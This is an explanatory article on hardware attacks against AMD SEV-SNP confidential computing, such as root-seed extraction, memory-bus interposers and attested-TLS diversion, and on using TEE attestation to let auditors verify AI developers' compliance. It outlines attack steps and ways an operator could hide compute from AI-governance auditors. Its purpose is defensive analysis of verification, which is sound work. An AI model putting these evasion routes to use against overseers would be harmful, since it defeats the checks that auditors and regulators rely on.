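Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data instead of changing it and requires control of only the hypervisor. An AMD processor saves time by predicting where a value sits in its cache from a short hash of the value's address. Two addresses can share a hash, so a read of one can briefly pick up the other's data. A family of attacks disclosed in July 2025 had already exploited this through timing. Skyfall showed that the processor also computes such hashes for physical and internal addresses, which exposes data that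 software cannot normally reach.

They combined this with a gap in the cleanup between host and guest. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, the processor leaves behind the part of the guest's saved state that it has already cached. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test guest. They had modified its kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, which made the theft easier than it would be against a customer's guest. A real attacker would have to advance the guest in small steps until the key appeared, which the researchers say an existing technique called SEV-Step can do. A guest that serves a language model handles similar keys, including those for its traffic with the GPU.

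Other leaks come from the memory encryption or from the chip's power use. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) exploits the hypervisor's ability to have encrypted guest pages moved. Moving a page to a new address changes its ciphertext, which gives the attacker more material for working out the contents. PowerHooK recovers secrets such as bytes of an AES key from power readings. AMD (2026) calls it a new way to exploit known weaknesses and points to a setting that restricts the hypervisor's access to those readings.

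### The signing secret stays in the chip

The VCEK is supposed to limit the damage when someone breaks old firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how. Each chip holds a root seed, and code fixed in the chip hashes this seed repeatedly to produce a series of values:

S_255 = root seed, S_(i−1) = H(S_i)

Here H is a one-way hash function. Firmware with security version v receives a secret derived from S_v. An attacker who compromises version 5 can compute the secrets for versions 4, 3 and so on by hashing further, but cannot reverse the hash to get the secret for version 6. The chip repeats this process for layers such as the SEV firmware and the microcode, each of which has its own version number. The scheme is secure only if attackers cannot obtain the root seed.

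Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, which belongs to Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the host and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a decryption flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses holding the secret but had not properly blocked writes. This flaw let them recover the seed in two independent ways.

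Once an attacker has a chip's seed, updating the firmware does not restore trust in the chip's reports. The seed is part of the silicon, and an update changes only how many times the chip hashes it. The attacker can therefore compute the signing key for the patched version and later ones. AMD's key server will supply a genuine certificate for that key, so the signature check passes. The attacker can put any measurement, policy or firmware version in a forged report, without running a confidential VM.

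Installing the update before an attack doesn't protect the seed either, because the attacker can roll back to old firmware, extract the seed and then reinstall the new version. Later attestation reports don't show the rollback.

A stolen seed lets an attacker forge reports for only one chip, but one is enough if the verifier accepts it. AMD could revoke the certificates of chips that it knows to be compromised, but attackers have no reason to reveal which chips they have compromised. Signing reports with a VLEK, the key that AMD issues to cloud providers, may not solve the problem, because the VCEK protects the VLEK's delivery to the chip. For valuable model weights, the cautious choice is to reject reports from EPYC 7003 processors unless the verifier has other grounds to trust the machine. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan, so their result doesn't justify rejecting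 reports from later generations.

### Nobody tampers with the memory bus

BadRAM (2024) made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses led to the same memory. AMD's boot-time check for such aliases counters this attack. Battering RAM (2025) used an interposer, a circuit placed between the processor and a memory module, that could change addresses after boot. Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server* (2025) puts the interposer's cost at under $50. The attack worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

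TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, observes traffic to the DDR5 memory in current servers without changing it. Because the ciphertext repeats, this was enough to recover cryptographic keys, including from an SEV-SNP guest with ciphertext hiding on. The attack also recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines.

TEE.fail also affects NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, although it did not extract a signing key from a GPU. It used stolen processor attestation keys to undermine the evidence for the combined processor and GPU system. An attacker who can forge the processor's report does not need to run the guest program that checks the GPU, so the workload can run without protection even though the GPU's key remains secret.

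DDRop, an attack from September 2026, can alter the contents of DDR5 memory by discarding writes. It uses an interposer whose parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labor and development, according to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Someone can install the interposer in minutes, and an attacker who controls the hypervisor and boot firmware then continues the attack through software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes it as the first interposer to interfere actively with DDR5.

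The RMP does not detect this kind of replay. Suppose a guest stores a value P₁ at physical address a and later tries to replace it with P₂.

1. The first write leaves the ciphertext C₁ = E_K(P₁ ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a) in memory.
2. The interposer discards the second write, so C₁ remains.
3. When the guest reads the address, the processor looks up the page's RMP entry. The owner and guest address are correct and the Validated bit is set, because nobody has reassigned or remapped the page.
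4. The processor decrypts C₁ with the same key and tweak and gets P₁. The guest receives an old value and no error.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with guests on both AMD and Intel platforms, but their most serious demonstrations were on Intel TDX, where they switched a guest into debug mode and forged a launch measurement. They do not describe forging an SEV-SNP attestation report this way.

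### Which attacks fall within the threat model

AMD does not plan to fix TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope, as it explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which concerns attackers with access to the motherboard. AMD had already stated this limit in its 2020 white paper, so the attacks have not changed its position.

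De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say that data-center staff, someone in the supply chain or an official with legal authority, for example, could get brief access to a server. Their argument is persuasive where the provider is the adversary, because the provider can open its own servers. But a patch alone would not fix the problem, because designers left out replay protection so that encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

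Attacks through the boot firmware are harder to exclude. Mior modifies the UEFI, the standard type of boot firmware on modern servers, to leave the routing settings unlocked. The paper justifies this by stating that "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI, thus an attacker can modify the UEFI". This reading matches AMD's white paper, and AMD is issuing fixes for Mior.

In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD credits Shen with reporting a way to run code on the Secure Processor. AMD says that the attack requires physical access and is out of scope, but offers fixes anyway. By contrast, Shen and Qin call their Milan attack software-only because an operator can replace the stored firmware through the server's remote-management controller. The bulletin may concern a separate report, since its fixes date from November and December 2025, before Shen and Qin reported their first Milan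 attack in January 2026. Even so, if an operator can replace the firmware remotely, the attack does not fall under an exclusion for physical access.

### Which fixes are available and how to check them

A fix passes from AMD to the server maker, then to the operator, who usually has to install new boot firmware and restart the machine. By December 2026, AMD had released its fixes for StackWarp and Fabricked to server makers. It lists microcode for Skyfall and SEV firmware for Mior, both dated August 12, 2026. It scheduled the full platform firmware for November (Skyfall) and December (Mior), with updates for embedded processors to follow. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* on November 11 that some fixes in that month's Intel and AMD bulletins were still pending or unavailable.

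A customer can use the version numbers in the attestation report to check that an update is installed, without relying on the operator's word. AMD's bulletins give the minimum versions to require, which differ by processor and component. For example, for two SEV-SNP flaws on the EPYC 9005 series whose fixes AMD (2026) published in May, the report must show a "TEE" version of at least 0x2. Sometimes the evidence of a fix is a separate status bit.

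| Problem | Release of fix | What to check in the report |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Microcode in July 2025; platform firmware from June to December 2025 | Microcode version at least 0xDE on standard Milan, 0x56 on standard Genoa and 0x51 on standard Turin chips |
| Fabricked | Platform firmware from November 26 to December 15, 2025 | SNP version at least 0x1D and mitigation bit 4 on EPYC 7003; 0x1C on 8004 and 9004; 0x5 on 9005 |
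| Code execution on the Secure Processor | Platform firmware in November and December 2025 | Platform information bit 5 |

AMD published its Fabricked bulletin in April 2026, more than four months after releasing the first fix. A verifier that raises its minimum versions only after a bulletin appears will accept vulnerable machines between the fix and the bulletin. Requiring the newest available firmware avoids some of that delay but may exclude servers whose makers have not yet passed on the update.

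Requiring a minimum version should also help against Mior once patched firmware has its own version number. The demonstrated forgery changed the guest's measurement but not the VCEK, so an unpatched machine should still show its old version. The check is useless against someone who has a Milan chip's root seed, because they can sign a report with any version the verifier requires. No field in the report shows whether someone has attached an interposer.

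## Using attestation to check claims about AI systems

Customers check attestation reports to protect their own data, but a regulator, an outside auditor or a treaty partner could use the same reports to check whether an AI developer is following a rule. Suppose the rule allows only approved models with certain safeguards. The developer builds a guest image that loads the model, filters prompts and keeps logs. The developer then lets the auditor request reports from its machines. If the measurements in the reports match the approved image, the auditor has evidence of compliance without seeing the weights or any user's messages.

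Gloria Z (2026) develops this proposal in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The image could run every prompt through safety classifiers and pass flagged conversations to a second confidential system for a moderation decision. It could also add a summary of each workload to a tamper-evident log. The main goal is to enforce safety rules without mass surveillance.

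The argument needs five premises:

1. The report is genuine.
2. The measurement covers everything that affects how the system behaves.
3. The report describes the machine that the auditor meant to check.
4. The measured code does what the developer claims.
5. The reports cover all the computing to which the rule applies.

Researchers have already forged attestation reports, so a valid signature does not prove that a report is genuine. The operator of a machine has the best opportunity to forge its reports, and when attestation is used to check claims about an AI system, the operator is often the party whose claims are being checked.

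### What the measurement covers

WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how hard the second premise is to satisfy. The service offers AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, and aims to keep the messages hidden from WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, states that the service uses EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential-computing mode. Before sending any messages to the service, the app checks an attestation report, much as an auditor would.

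Before releasing WhatsApp Private Processing, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws. Its consultants had access to the source code and deployed machines, and they considered attackers inside Meta. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Two of those eight involved inputs that the launch measurement left out.

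Meta's host gave each guest a disk image at startup, with a file that set environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have put a malicious library on that disk and set the variable LD_PRELOAD to make Linux load it into a program. The library would have run with full administrator rights inside the guest, and the attestation report would still have matched. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, all from a short list of safe characters.

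The other was the set of ACPI tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor could supply these tables, which can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs during boot. The consultants added a table for an invented device and used it to write a value of their choice into guest memory. The RMP would not stop such a write, because the guest's own kernel performs it. Meta has since included the table's expected hash in the launch measurement, and new boot firmware checks the table against it.

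The consultants also found that guests did not check the GPU's attestation report. The WhatsApp app accepted the firmware version in the SEV-SNP report without comparing it with the VCEK certificate, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. Meta fixed both problems. It resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity.

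Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to treat anything a TEE loads as hostile unless it is measured, and predicts that other deployments will repeat these mistakes. The attestation reports would have remained valid despite the two measurement flaws, so a regulator who only compared hashes would have missed them. The consultants found them by reading source code and attacking running systems.

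Meta now extends the launch measurement through a chain of checks. The measured initial file system contains the hash of the main one, and software there checks each program, model and system prompt before loading it. The guest then puts a hash of the resulting evidence into the 64 bytes of report data.

A rule about approved models depends on a similar chain of checks that extends to the model's weights. Gloria Z warns that a poor hashing scheme could give two models with significantly different properties the same hash. This could happen if the scheme does not fix the order of the weights, or if the program hashes them too early in loading, before it converts them to a lower precision.

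### Which machine is answering

An ordinary website proves its identity with a certificate that ties its name to a key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the encrypted connection, and some versions send the report in place of the usual certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analyzed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. They found that the client checks what software the server runs but not which server it is. The flaw is in the protocol, so it does not depend on a bug in Intel's or AMD's chips. It allows what they call a diversion attack:

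1. An auditor opens a connection to a particular server in the developer's data center.
2. Someone who controls the network sends the connection to another machine that runs the same image.
3. That machine returns a genuine report and proves that it holds the key named there.
4. Every check passes, and the auditor wrongly records the first server as compliant.

Sardar and colleagues add that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could endanger all attested TLS connections. An attacker with the root seed of a single Milan chip, for example, could divert connections to a machine that forges its reports.

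*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, diverting a connection to another machine is a threat only if physical attacks are feasible on that machine. It proposes guaranteeing which organization the machine belongs to. This makes sense for users who only want their prompts kept secret, because another sound machine would protect them equally well. It helps an auditor less, because a developer could route every inspection to one compliant group of its own servers.

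A draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, recommends using attestation alongside ordinary server authentication and tying each report to an identifier assigned by the infrastructure provider. An auditor inspecting the provider itself would need an independent list of machines. The chip ID in a VCEK-signed report could support such a list. Meta already publishes a hash of each chip's VCEK certificate in an external log, but Hess and colleagues note that outsiders cannot use the log to confirm that the chips are sound.

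In a relay attack, an impostor forwards the client's challenge to a genuine machine and passes off that machine's report as its own. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways to tie a report to a connection during the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the session. Using ProVerif, a tool for analyzing security protocols, they proved all seven insecure. In September 2026 they still listed Meta's system as vulnerable. Meta's reports now include a hash of the server's public key. The attack on that kind of design requires the matching private key, which an attacker would have to steal from the guest or obtain by exploiting a flaw in how the guest created it.

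The researchers recommend producing the report after the handshake, when it can be tied to secrets unique to that session. In April, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, 2026), and Trail of Bits recommends a draft standard that takes the same approach. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which attests that the server's temporary session key came from inside the confidential VM and requires no changes to existing applications.

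### What the measured code does

A matching measurement does not show what the code does, so an auditor has to read the source code and then establish that the running program was built from it. A reproducible build makes the second step possible. The developer publishes the source and the exact version of every tool and library used to build it. Anyone can then compile the source into the same bytes, calculate the launch measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report.

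Hess and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a compromised guest still passes attestation. A Meta engineer replaces the guest's boot firmware with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The firmware behaves normally in tests, and Meta approves it and publishes its measurement. The engineer then alters the initial file system until its hash begins with the right 4 bytes, which takes about 4.3 billion (2^32) attempts and is feasible on an ordinary computer. The altered file system gives the engineer full control of the guest.

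Meta has since automated its builds and now records the source or hash of every component, which makes it harder for one employee to do this unnoticed. But the images are still not fully reproducible, so outsiders cannot rely on the source code alone. Gloria Z describes a common alternative in which a build service such as GitHub Actions signs a statement linking the program to its source, though the auditor then has to trust that service.

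A public log addresses a different danger, that a developer might give one user or auditor a special version of the software. Meta submits the hash of each release to a log run by the internet company Cloudflare, and the WhatsApp app rejects software without Cloudflare's signature. Meta can still release malicious software, but doing so leaves a record for researchers to investigate. The log has no cryptographic structure that lets outsiders detect changes to past entries, so its users have to trust Cloudflare.

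The log also does not guarantee a timely inspection. Meta typically releases software containing undisclosed security fixes to researchers within 90 days. Hess and colleagues report that the guest images expire after three weeks, so an image could be retired before an outside researcher sees it.

Reading the code matters even when the developer is honest, because a program may send data out by design. In Private Processing, a model can turn part of a user's prompt into a web search and send it unencrypted to Meta's servers outside the TEE. Meta limits this to five searches of 100 characters per prompt, does not link them to the user's identity, and lets users turn the feature off. Even so, a valid attestation report does not prove to an auditor that nothing from a conversation leaves the TEE.

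Developers of the most advanced models may not want to publish their inference code, because it can contain valuable techniques. Meta avoids much of this problem by using the open-source engine vLLM and keeping no code private. But it keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes. An auditor can see that a system prompt has changed but cannot read the new instructions, even though they may affect the safeguards.

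Gloria Z leaves open whether an auditor can check a system without seeing its proprietary parts. Secret weights may do little harm, because they are numbers the program operates on. Secret code is a bigger problem, because the auditor cannot tell what it does with the weights. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could inspect the code, but everyone else would have to trust that reviewer.

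### Testing a model without revealing it

Even if the code is sound, someone has to decide whether the model itself is acceptable. A developer may not want to give an auditor the weights, while the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose testing the model inside a TEE in three steps:

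1. The developer and the auditor securely load the model, the test program and the questions.
2. The TEE runs the tests.
3. It produces a signed record of the results for a public registry, where users can check that they are talking to a model that passed.

This would let other people rely on a score without trusting the developer's account of it. But the score is only as informative as the test, and a model could pass a weak safety test and still behave badly in use. The method is also unproven on the largest models. Gloria Z writes that research on TEE-based verification has shown promising results with a small model inside a processor's TEE, but that the techniques still need testing with frontier models and in production.

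### Computing that nobody declares

An attestation report describes one guest and does not list others on the same host. SEV-SNP isolates guests from each other, so the attested guest cannot inspect the others either. The hypervisor can start a second VM on that host, with a different model and no safeguards, while the first continues to produce valid reports. On a server with eight GPUs, for example, the operator could assign seven to the approved guest and keep one for other work. The operator could also leave some servers out of the attestation scheme.

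Gloria Z shows how much a small gap could matter in a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. Suppose the operator hides 1 percent of this capacity:

- hidden GPUs: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100
- hidden speed: 100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second
- time to reach 10^24 operations: 10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The total of 10^24 operations is the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty, and the post rounds the time to 100 days. Real workloads rarely keep GPUs at full speed, and at 40 percent of that speed the hidden GPUs would need about 290 days. To rule out reaching the threshold within a year, even at full speed, an auditor could leave at most about 32 GPUs unaccounted for, or 0.3 percent of the total.

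Attestation alone cannot provide such a bound, so Gloria Z suggests several additional checks. One is compute accounting, which compares the declared work with measurements of what each chip has done. However, detailed performance counters can leak secrets, and according to Meta, confidential mode on the H100 locks them for this reason. Meta exports coarser figures, including GPU utilization, memory use and power draw, and an auditor might be able to use these instead.

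Power and network monitoring covers the whole building and does not rely on the chips' reports. Training and inference have different patterns of power use and network traffic, so a training run might stand out in a facility declared to run only inference. Monitoring might not detect 1 percent of the GPUs doing something else. An auditor could also have a GPU run a quick calculation on weights that it supposedly holds in memory. If the GPU had loaded another model, it would have to fetch the weights first and would return the result too late.

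The auditor can also recompute random samples. The operator declares that a certain model produced a certain output from a certain input, and commits to all three by publishing hashes. The auditor later picks some declarations, and a confidential VM repeats the work without revealing the data. If a fraction f of the declarations is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

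1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of declarations are false, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This calculation applies only to declared work. Sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway would help reveal undeclared inference, because users have to receive the answers, but a secret training run might send almost nothing out of the building until it finished. Together, these checks would force a cheating operator to keep several kinds of evidence consistent, but Gloria Z still lists completeness, meaning whether the operator has declared all its work, as a problem with no settled solution.

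### A cloud company or a state as the operator

Confidential computing was developed to protect against commercial threats, such as a cloud company that cuts corners or an employee who abuses administrator rights. The company could lose customers if it were caught, and locked cages and cameras make it harder for a single employee to attach an interposer. An auditor checking such a company could therefore reasonably give a valid attestation report some weight.

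A state that wants to evade a treaty has far more options. It may own the machines and have years to prepare them before an inspector arrives. It may also be able to pressure the chip maker into handing over a chip's secret key or certifying a false one, which would let it forge reports without attacking the hardware. Meta's white paper explicitly excludes collusion with its hardware vendors from its threat model. That exclusion may be acceptable for a messaging app, but treaty verification has to account for such collusion.

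AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American companies. A rival government would have to trust that the United States had not obtained false certificates from them. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable. Requiring signatures from several parties would reduce reliance on any one of them, and open chip designs would make part of the hardware easier to inspect, but neither is available for today's EPYC processors. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem for the whole approach.

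Supporters reply that the system can build on private-inference services that Apple, Google, Meta and Tinfoil already sell or operate. In these services, software on the user's device makes many of the checks that an auditor would need. The companies also have a commercial reason to extend TEEs to GPUs, publish software logs and fix flaws in attestation. Regulators could add their own requirements to these services, which should cost less and meet less resistance than building a separate system.

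The reply is persuasive for checks on individual services. Meta paid for a demanding review and fixed most of the serious flaws before launch. But Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from defending against the most extreme adversaries. They also have no obvious commercial reason to account for every GPU they own, because a customer only needs to know about the machine that handles their data. Governments would probably have to pay for that accounting.
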